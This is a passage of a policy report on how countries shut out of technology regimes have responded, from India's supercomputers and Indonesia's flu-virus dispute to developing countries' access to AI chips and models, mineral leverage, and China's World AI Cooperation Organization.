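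In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to provide $18 million to help Indonesia and five other developing countries make and stockpile vaccines, but the standoff over virus sharing continued. In May all WHO members agreed to work towards fairer sharing of vaccines. Indonesia resumed some sharing of viruses in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, though the wider dispute continued.

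In 2011, about four and a half years after Indonesia's refusal, the WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that use the WHO's flu network now pay yearly towards pandemic preparation (WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*). Companies and other recipients of the viruses also sign contracts promising benefits such as vaccines or medicines. By its fifteenth year the framework had raised $350 million and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That is a small share for low- and middle-income countries, which have more than four-fifths of the world's people, but in 2006 they had no guaranteed share.

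Indonesia had the support of many developing countries, and it also helped that rich countries badly wanted warning of a pandemic. Unequal access to vaccines arose again during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, while negotiations were still under way (*Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*). That made Indonesia's complaint harder to dismiss.

The refusal also put people at risk, including Indonesians, and encouraged other claims to own viruses. In 2016 Brazilian law made it difficult for foreign researchers to obtain Zika samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that American scientists got their samples in Puerto Rico after Zika spread there. Brazil lost its bargaining power once the virus was available elsewhere.

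Extending the flu bargain to other diseases has been slow. Governments are still negotiating an annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement that would cover other pathogens with pandemic potential. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). The annex was still unfinished in November, with a deadline of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

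### China and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a well-known example of a dissatisfied country founding a new institution, though it concerns money rather than technology. In December 2010 the governors of the IMF agreed to move about six percentage points of its quotas, which largely determine votes, to emerging and developing economies. China's share would rise from 4% to 6.4%. The change required acceptance by countries with 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 17%, could block it. Congress did not approve it for five years.

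In October 2013, with IMF reform stalled, President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to finance projects such as roads and power lines. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but the UK announced in March 2015 that it would, and Germany, France and Italy quickly followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in capital. China holds slightly more than a quarter of the votes, so it can veto major decisions that require a three-quarters majority, much as the United States can veto major decisions at the IMF.

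The AIIB's lending has mostly complemented that of existing banks. Three of its first four loans, in June 2016, went to projects it financed jointly with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank or the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. India, a rival of China, became its largest borrower. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the AIIB suspended its business with Russia, although Russia is one of its largest shareholders.

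The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is more of a rival in influence, since its headquarters and president are in Beijing and the United States and Japan are not members. In 2023 Canada suspended its participation after a Canadian executive at the bank resigned and accused the Chinese Communist Party of dominating it. The bank denied the accusation.

Resentment over IMF votes cannot fully explain the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The IMF lends to governments in financial crises, so an infrastructure bank does not replace it. China also had enormous foreign reserves to invest, construction companies looking for work abroad, and little say in the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States are the largest shareholders, and Asian countries wanted the loans.

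Congress finally passed the IMF reform in December 2015, a week before the AIIB's founding agreement took effect. The US treasury secretary, Jack Lew, had warned that year that the delay was damaging American influence, and the new bank made his argument more persuasive. China stayed in the IMF and gained a larger share there, as well as a bank of its own.

### Argentina and Brazil join the missile regime

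Missile controls had also targeted Argentina and Brazil, but they responded by giving up missile programmes and joining the MTCR. In the 1980s Argentina was developing the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres, in partnership with Egypt and with money from Iraq. MTCR members made it harder to buy foreign parts for the missile, and the United States pressed Argentina to cancel it.

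President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, wanted American investment and closer relations with Washington. His government cancelled the Condor in 1991, sent components abroad for destruction, and joined the MTCR in 1993. Brazil also had several missile projects. In 1995 it declared that it had no long-range military missiles and no plans to make or export them, and it joined the MTCR that October. It was able to keep its civilian space-launch programme.

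External pressure was only part of the reason. Both countries had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and were ending their nuclear rivalry with each other. Neither needed long-range missiles to deter an enemy. The Condor was expensive, and Iraq was no longer a possible customer after it invaded Kuwait.

Joining brought Argentina and Brazil into the groups that write the rules. Both also became members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and took part in the consensus that granted India its waiver in 2008. Argentina held the chair in 2015 (Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG*). The technical benefits were less certain. Brazil's VLS space launcher never reached orbit, and an explosion at the launch site killed 21 people in 2003.

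### Why famous cases can mislead

India's response to exclusion is the easiest to find because a country that builds its own supercomputer makes news. Most countries that could not freely buy a Cray in 1988 never built anything comparable. Histories of supercomputing omit them, which makes successful responses look more common than they were.

India is also unusual. It had many scientists, a government willing to pay them for decades, and a strong reason to want missiles and nuclear weapons whether or not other countries sold it the technology. PARAM is therefore weak evidence of what Bangladesh would do if it could not buy AI chips.

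A fairer test compares all the countries in a similar position at the same time. Several countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had or wanted long-range missiles in its early years. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and eventually Libya gave them up, while India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea continued. All eight faced restrictions, so exclusion cannot explain why only some of them stopped. The four that continued had dangerous rivals nearby or feared an American attack. For most of the other four, the danger had faded or had never been great.

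Officials who defend controls can make the opposite mistake when they point to the countries that gave up, because some of those countries would have done so anyway for lack of money. The famous cases also don't show how many projects the controls delayed or kept from starting.

### How long did it take?

| Case | Response | Time taken | Result | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, supercomputers | Built PARAM | 4 years (1987–1991) | Useful machine with imported chips | Parallel computing had become practical |
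| India, rocket engine | Developed its own | 20 years (1994–2014) | Working engine; later joined the MTCR | ISRO's earlier choices |
| India, nuclear trade | Built reactors, kept its weapons | 34 years (1974–2008) | Waiver, but no membership | US interest in India as a partner |
| NPT members without nuclear weapons | Stayed and adopted a ban treaty | 47 years (1970–2017) | No disarmament through the ban so far | Humanitarian campaign |
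| Indonesia, flu vaccines | Withheld virus samples | 4½ years (2006–2011) | Guaranteed share of some vaccines | Fear of a pandemic |
| China, IMF votes | Founded the AIIB | 5 years (2010–2016) | New bank and, separately, more IMF votes | Large reserves, demand for infrastructure |
| Argentina and Brazil, missiles | Gave up programmes and joined | 6 and 8 years (from 1987) | Seats in the MTCR | Civilian rule, less rivalry |

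These periods measure different things. PARAM's four years cover an engineering project, while the 34 years before the nuclear waiver also include long stretches in which India was barely negotiating. The starting dates are debatable too. Counting the rocket engine from ISRO's first work in 1971 would give 43 years instead of 20.

Still, the quick responses relied on things the countries already had or could buy. C-DAC could buy its processors, Indonesia had the viruses, and China had the money. ISRO, by contrast, had to learn to make an engine that few countries had mastered, and no foreign supplier would teach it how. The NPT's non-nuclear members wanted other countries to give up their most powerful weapons, but had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

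### What carries over to AI

Judging by these time lags, a two-year pause in AI development would probably end before an excluded country had built an alternative or won new terms. If the agreement lasted thirty years, even a response that took as long as the rocket engine could succeed before it ended. AI could shorten the engineering work, but not necessarily the negotiations.

The approach India used to build PARAM is harder to follow now. India got around a control on finished computers by importing processors and linking them together, but the United States now controls the AI processors themselves. Its limit on rented computing power also covers linked data centres. A Pakistani equivalent of C-DAC could still link weaker chips that fall below the limits, but it would need more electricity and engineering work. India can currently import advanced chips without a licence, so it has less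 reason to repeat the effort.

Johnston's account of outdated thresholds applies more directly to AI chips. An export limit of 195 million operations a second covered supercomputers when officials set it, but by 1993 it also covered ordinary workstations. American companies that wanted to export the workstations lobbied for a higher limit. The thresholds for AI chips will come under the same pressure as chips improve, and Nvidia has already helped to defeat one set of worldwide controls.

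The United States would find it much harder to remove China as an alternative supplier today than it did to remove Russia in 1993. Russia was then poor enough to give up a technology transfer to India's space agency, ISRO, in exchange for space contracts. China has far more money and wants its own chip industry for strategic reasons, so a similar offer would hardly tempt it. A country denied American AI today may therefore not need to wait as long as ISRO did.

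Indonesia's tactic would work for fewer countries in AI governance. A government can refuse to host data centres, supply minerals or admit inspectors, but companies can often go elsewhere, as American scientists did when Zika reached Puerto Rico. Malaysia would have more bargaining power if Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also refused. Inspections are an exception, because access to sites in Thailand would not replace access to a site in Malaysia where a company had trained a frontier model.

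Argentina and Brazil also had groups they could join. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group were exclusive, but both admitted countries their controls had once targeted and gave them a part in decisions. The United States writes its AI chip rules alone, so Indonesia can ask Washington for a licence or better treatment but cannot join a group that sets the rules.

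## Are developing countries turning to other suppliers of chips and models?

Indonesia has no vote on American chip rules, but it could buy from another supplier if one had good products. By late 2026 China was offering chips, data centres and models to developing countries. Many people in those countries already used Chinese models, but China had exported hardly any of its AI chips.

### Chinese chips

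Huawei's Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia's. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI programme would run on them. Her office later retracted the remark, and Huawei confirmed to Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. That summer Huawei offered foreign customers only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones. Some US officials concluded that they did not need to hurry to approve American exports, according to a report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

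Huawei's most serious known attempt to export chips was in Egypt. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reported that Huawei had offered to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, mostly for training models, and to build the data centres within a year. Huawei had not completed a confirmed sale abroad before then. The order would have matched only a few hundred of Nvidia's best processors, but the US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Xi Jinping visited Cairo.

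Soon after Xi Jinping left Cairo, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per Nvidia H100 chip, 200 megawatts could power about 140,000 chips. But $1 billion would buy at most 40,000, even if none of it went towards the building, so the price probably excludes most of the chips or covers only a first phase. Egypt could still buy from Huawei as well.

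Malaysia may become the first government to openly choose Chinese AI chips. It is seriously considering Huawei hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) programme meant to give it more control over national data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Malaysia had signed nothing when the story appeared in September, and Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear.

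Huawei has offered overseas customers computing power for rent on its Ascend 950 clusters since November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei and several partners also opened a 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) cluster for foreign customers on China's southern coast, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Renting is quicker than building, but a government that wants to keep its data at home, as Malaysia does, would gain little from sending it to a cluster in China.

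### How many chips can Huawei spare?

The research group Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei and Nvidia can produce. The prices are for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300, and the Huawei price is assumed.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Price of a leading chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
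| Trillion operations a second per dollar (4-bit) | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei exported 5% of that output, its foreign customers together would get the equivalent of about 44,000 H100s. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed each middle-tier country about 50,000 by default, though over three years.

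The last row of the table is more encouraging for buyers. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can write. A ministry that wanted to run an existing model rather than train one might get reasonable value from Huawei's chips, although Nvidia would still have an advantage because its software is more mature.

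The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips, limits Huawei's chip production. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. The Ascend 910C, the chip Malaysia is considering, has relied on processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026, so Malaysia could struggle to order more of these chips later.

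### US pressure on buyers

In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break US law. The warning relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item they know was involved in a violation of US export controls. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) states that Chinese firms probably developed or made these chips in violation of the controls. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), a lawyer's analysis, points out that the notice addresses foreign companies as well as American ones. A Malaysian company that bought the chips would therefore find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the probable violation.

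The US guidance named Huawei's 910C chip. No government has yet tested Washington's authority by openly refusing to comply, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The US threat is most effective against buyers who also want American chips, such as Malaysian data centres. If Nvidia's halt on shipments to Southeast Asia lasted, those buyers would have less to lose by choosing Huawei.

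### Data centres

American companies run most of the large AI computing hubs that others can rent. A 2025 Oxford survey of cloud providers counted 87 hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones. Developing countries have gained more of these hubs since 2024, but many of the new ones use American chips, whoever owns them. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa and later another 9,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

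Chinese cloud companies are growing abroad too. Tencent, for example, has been preparing to open its first cloud region in Malaysia (Tanner, *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*). Lee, who writes for the US government-funded outlet Alhurra, counts dozens of agreements with Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture, but many of the other contracts are secret, so the true total could be much higher.

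Chinese data centres abroad may well depend on American chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. Malaysian operators are now suspected of such arrangements. In November 2026, YTL Power denied a report that its data-centre unit had helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access to Nvidia*).

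A Kenyan start-up that chose a Chinese model to avoid depending on Washington might be using one trained on Nvidia chips in Johor. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in China. The US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies could slow the development of the next generation of Chinese models.

### Who uses Chinese models?

In January 2026, Microsoft published some of the few country-level estimates of DeepSeek's share of chatbot use, including about 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The highest shares outside China were in Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%), where American companies mostly do not offer their chatbots. Even Microsoft, which sells competing products and has an interest in alarming Washington about Chinese competition, put DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia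 at less than a fifth.

Developers' use is easier to measure. In 2025, OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% of weekly use in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. This is good evidence that programmers like Chinese models. But Asia accounted for 29% of all use on the service, South America for about 1% and Africa for half a percent, so the study provides almost no evidence about programmers in South America or Africa.

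Download counts are more common but less useful. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found in 2025 that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones, with about 17% of the previous year's downloads of open models compared with 16%. But download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An automated test may download the same file thousands of times, and a bank in Dhaka may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The global totals also don't show which countries the downloads went to or whether anyone kept using the models.

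Developers of regional models have built on both Chinese and American models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on American models, but in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen, which covers 119 languages and dialects. In Latin America, a Chilean-led group built Latam-GPT on Meta's Llama, reportedly spending about $550,000. Both groups adapted a free foreign model to their own languages, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

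It is much less clear that customers changed supplier because of the US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Indian calls to switch were mostly proposals, and the shutdown was too brief to force many customers to move. Chinese developers were also releasing new models. CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026) includes a photograph of Moonshot showing its Kimi K3 in Shanghai that July. A rise in Chinese models' share over the summer could mean that the models had improved.

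Comparing customers inside and outside the United States could separate these explanations. Both groups lost access to Fable 5 at the same time, and both could try Kimi K3. If foreign customers then moved away from Anthropic faster than Americans did, fear of another order would be a plausible reason. OpenRouter and the cloud companies have the monthly figures to check this.

Open-weight models are still the best fallback that most developing countries have. Ghana's government, for example, can keep a copy of Alibaba's Qwen whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But it would need hardware to run the model and would depend on Alibaba for new versions, and Alibaba already keeps the weights of some of its strongest models closed.

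### What national AI programmes cost

Some governments want to own more of the technology. India and Brazil announced their main programmes in 2024.

| | India | Brazil | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | ₹104 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | R$23 billion (about $4 billion), 2024–2028 | 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) |
| Budget per person | Less than $1 | About $19 | About $14 |
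| Compute | Access to about 38,000 processors | Plans for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers | Not yet decided |

The totals cover different things. Brazil's includes nearly R$14 billion for innovation in companies, much of it credit, and R$5.8 billion for infrastructure and AI development. India has concentrated on making compute cheap by paying private data centres to offer processors to researchers and start-ups at an average of about ₹65 ($0.75) an hour, roughly a third of the usual price. India's 2026–27 budget gave the programme ₹10 billion, half the amount in the previous budget, so the announced total is not a reliable indication of what India will spend.

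Neither programme comes close to the frontier. India gave one start-up, Sarvam, access to 4,096 Nvidia H100s, which would need about two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% of peak speed. Sarvam used them to build smaller models that work well in Indian languages, and released two in February 2026. India has gained control over its models but still depends on American hardware.

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that high public debt leaves governments in developing countries little money for AI industrial policies, and that these governments often measure the policies' full cost poorly. It recommends better governance and conditions in which businesses can put AI to productive use. The argument is convincing for a country like Malawi, where a clinic could benefit from AI long before the country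 owned a computing cluster.

The Center for Global Development's advice is about cost, but governments also worry about control. The more widely a country uses an American service, the more it stands to lose if the US government cuts off access. The cheapest protection is probably to make sure important public services can switch to an open-weight model on rented or local hardware. That would be slower and less capable than a frontier model, but it would cost far less than a national supercomputer.

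### American exports and partnerships

In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the government can support these with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States added an initiative to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages. After Huawei made its bid, Egypt got a similar combination of companies and diplomats.

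A package could ease the shortage of finance, but it would also tie the buyer to American suppliers at every level. The US government could still restrict their sales later.

The State Department began a separate partnership, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Its early members were mostly rich countries such as Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. India was not among them, which its opposition politicians treated as a diplomatic failure. It joined two months later, and the Philippines followed that spring. The other members want India's chip designers and huge market, and the Philippines' nickel and chip-packaging factories. A country without such assets would find it harder to join, and membership gives no country a vote on BIS's licensing rules.

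### Price, language and finance compared with grievance

Resentment at exclusion could explain some purchases, but the plans often predate the restrictions that might have caused it. Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei more than two months before the United States announced its November chip rule. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to foreign customers eleven days after the rule took effect, but TechNode reports that it was following a timetable from September. The rule did not cause either project, though it may bring both more customers.

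Ordinary commercial reasons explain the spread of Chinese models fairly well. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which matters where a $20 monthly subscription is a large part of a salary. A Singaporean government programme with no obvious quarrel with Washington chose Qwen over American models because it handles Southeast Asian languages well. Usage figures alone cannot show whether people use DeepSeek because they are angry about AI summits or because they want a cheap chatbot.

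Denying countries the technology has a clearer effect. DeepSeek does best in places like Cuba and Belarus, where people cannot easily get American products and have little choice, whether or not they resent it. American restrictions can therefore create customers for China even where nobody cares about having a say in AI governance. Egypt's experience suggests another motive, since a government that invites bids from both sides may mainly want a better price. Egypt got the US government's attention with an offer of about 2,000 chips.

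### Could minerals be a source of bargaining power?

At the UN, the DRC's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to minerals. Her country mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt, but few of the minerals in AI hardware would give a developing country control over that hardware.

| Mineral | Use in AI hardware | Main mining countries | Main refiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Thin layers in some chips; some backup batteries | DRC, Indonesia | China |
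| Tantalum | Capacitors; barrier layers in chips | DRC, Rwanda, Brazil | China and several others |
| Copper | Wiring and power supply | Chile, DRC, Peru | China, Chile |
| Gallium | Power electronics | By-product, mostly of aluminium refining in China | China |

The DRC has already restricted cobalt exports, for reasons unrelated to AI. It suspended all exports in February 2025 because prices had collapsed, and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The 2026 quota is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. The price of cobalt more than doubled within a year, so the DRC can influence it.

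The Democratic Republic of Congo could not easily use its control over cobalt exports to put pressure on American AI companies. China refines most Congolese cobalt, Chinese companies own several of the largest mines, and most of the metal goes into batteries for cars and electronics. An export ban would hurt Chinese refiners first. Data centres use very little cobalt, and their operators can choose backup batteries that contain none.

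Tantalum would be a better choice, since AI servers use tantalum capacitors and the DRC mines roughly 40% of the world's supply. But rebels backed by Rwanda have held Rubaya, one of the most important mining areas, since 2024. The government in Kinshasa cannot enforce a ban on ore it does not control, and smugglers already carry much of it across the border. Copper matters more to data centres than either metal, but Chile and Peru would willingly sell more, and the DRC depends on copper for much of its export income.

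Indonesia had more success with nickel. It banned exports of raw ore in 2020, and mostly Chinese companies then built smelters there to keep their supply. Indonesia had large reserves, the buyers were willing to invest, and the government asked for factories, which companies could provide. Companies that buy ore could not, however, give a government a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

Countries that refine minerals have the strongest position. China makes about 98% of the world's gallium, and when it stopped exports to the United States in December 2024, American buyers had few other suppliers. A developing country could build refineries, but that takes years, cheap electricity and a buyer willing to pay more than China charges.

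The DRC has used its minerals to bargain with the US, but not over AI. In December 2025, the two governments signed a partnership that gives American companies preferential access to Congolese minerals, alongside a US-brokered peace agreement between the DRC and Rwanda. The deal left US restrictions on chip exports to the DRC in place. Rebels had captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the east of the country, earlier that year, and the Congolese government presumably wanted help with the war much more than it wanted chips.

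## Are rival AI governance blocs forming?

A governance bloc needs common rules and institutions of its own. Switching to Huawei chips doesn't by itself put a country in one, because the country may still follow the same AI rules as everyone else. The most likely candidate for such a bloc is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai on July 16, 2026.

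### How China came to propose an organisation

Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Britain's Bletchley summit. In it, China called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and for developing countries to have a greater voice. China also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, an obvious reference to American chip controls, and supported risk-based testing, human control over AI, and UN discussions about a new international institution. Having its own initiative did not stop China from signing the Bletchley declaration.

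The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) repeated the appeal for global cooperation. A year later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua, the state news agency, presented the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide in *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea again in November 2025 at a summit of Pacific economies. No country publicly announced that it would join until the signing ceremony eight months later.

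### What the founders agreed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai and meant to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions in its notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development.

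The ministry's summary leaves out how members will vote, who will pay, and whether the organisation can bind anyone. Those details will largely determine whether Togo has any influence. If each state had one vote, the other members could outvote China. If votes depended on contributions, China could have a veto, as it does at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

In an opinion piece about the proposal, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) praised a plan to give companies voting rights and let countries join in stages. It is unclear whether the agreement includes either idea. Giving companies votes would be an odd response to governments' complaints that companies write the rules, especially if Alibaba had a vote and no American developer took part.

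Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on November 18 and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian news site Vesti. Such treaties usually take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. WAICO has many signatures but little activity so far. On November 9, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about preparations to get the organisation running, Yicai reported.

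### Who joined and who stayed out

Besides China, the original signatories were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to the Reuters report *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

Eight more countries signed in the last two days of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November 9 Guo counted 38 founding members, so one more country must have signed. Many governments that could have signed in July did not. Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) records official representatives from 102 countries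 and international organisations at the conference that began the day after the ceremony.

The regional breakdown shows that Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Barbados were not among the original 29, although Barbados's prime minister had demanded a say in the rules. India apparently stayed out too. Neither China nor Reuters named it, and a reporter who mentioned Serbia would hardly have left out India.

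If WAICO is a response to exclusion, its members should be countries that other arrangements left out, and to some extent they are. Official announcements and news reports identify 21 founders besides China. Fourteen of these were in the country groups that needed US licences for advanced chips, going by the lists of January 2025. Even if none of the remaining 16 founders were in those groups, the share would be

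14 ÷ 37 ≈ 38%

compared with roughly a quarter of all countries. Only two of the 21, Brazil and Indonesia, had signed the Bletchley declaration.

But countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba are in those groups because they are on bad terms with Washington, which would be reason enough to join a Chinese organisation. All ten full members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that China and Russia dominate, are also founders of WAICO, except India. Much of WAICO's membership therefore follows alignments that existed before any complaint about AI.

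Tanzania is a better example of a country looking for a place in AI governance. It needs no US licence for ordinary chip imports, and it had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's 2024 count. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside the United States and signed up to WAICO five months later.

### What China offers

The day after the signing, Xi said WAICO was a major Chinese move to answer the Global South's call, according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also offered developing countries help with AI skills, usually described as 5,000 training places over five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* instead describes Chinese funding for 5,000 AI research projects, as well as training programmes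 and seminars. The difference matters because a research project could cost many times as much as a training place.

If the offer is for training places and China divided them equally among the other 37 founders, each would get

5,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 37 ≈ 27 places a year

That would make a noticeable difference in Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, but hardly any in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million. China could also give many of the places to countries outside WAICO, which would leave fewer for each founder.

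China also promised cooperation centres with the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, the Arab League, the SCO, the African Union, Latin America and the BRICS countries. Kenya could benefit from an African Union centre, and India from a BRICS one, without joining WAICO. Non-members can also download open-weight Chinese models. This makes WAICO look less exclusive, but it also means a member would lose little by leaving.

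### Response to exclusion or Chinese statecraft?

Critics think WAICO benefits China more than the countries it is meant to help. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls the agreement a significant step by Beijing to institutionalise its influence over the rules for new technologies. CGTN's piece acknowledges a US State Department warning about the export of "techno-authoritarian governance", but dismisses such criticism as more reflexive than reasoned.

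That influence could become most concrete through technical standards. If 38 governments wrote tenders around a standard that Huawei's products already met, its competitors would have to adapt or lose sales. China could also cite WAICO as proof that developing countries prefer its approach, even if most joined for the training. António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige without making it a UN body.

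China's defenders can fairly argue that developing countries have a real grievance and that others had three years to address it. Dominica has no seat in the network of safety institutes and was not invited to Bletchley. Even a weak vote in the Shanghai organization would give its government more say than it had. China has not announced that members must buy its technology or leave other groups, and several founding members cooperate closely with the United States.

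The two explanations are compatible, as they were for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A good test of WAICO would be whether its members gain power over anything that China would prefer to decide alone. For example, they might help choose the evaluations that a Chinese frontier model must pass before release, or receive a warning when one behaves dangerously. None of WAICO's published functions goes that far. WAICO offers something on the South Centre's demands about training, open-source AI and technical standards, but nothing definite on evaluating models. So far it addresses complaints about access much better than complaints about who makes the decisions.

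### BRICS and the Finnish-Norwegian call

BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has grown to include Indonesia, Iran, Egypt, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, about three weeks before China proposed WAICO. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed national sovereignty, fair access to technology and open-source cooperation.

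This is close to what China wants, but it is not a commitment to a Chinese-led system. At least five BRICS members (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran) helped found WAICO. India holds the BRICS chair in 2026 and insists on each nation's right to deploy AI as it chooses. BRICS works by consensus, so it could hardly adopt binding AI rules against India's wishes.

The SCO has been similarly cautious. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which SCO leaders support connected AI infrastructure, joint training and investment. The passages on applications and investment include the qualifier "on a voluntary basis". Because membership requires so little, India and Pakistan can both belong despite disagreeing on most issues.

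Finland and Norway's September 2026 call for testing, backed by 22 leaders, concerns frontier models much more directly. Neither country has a leading frontier developer, so they too are asking for a say over technology that others build. However, they are rich and have much easier access to chips than most WAICO members.

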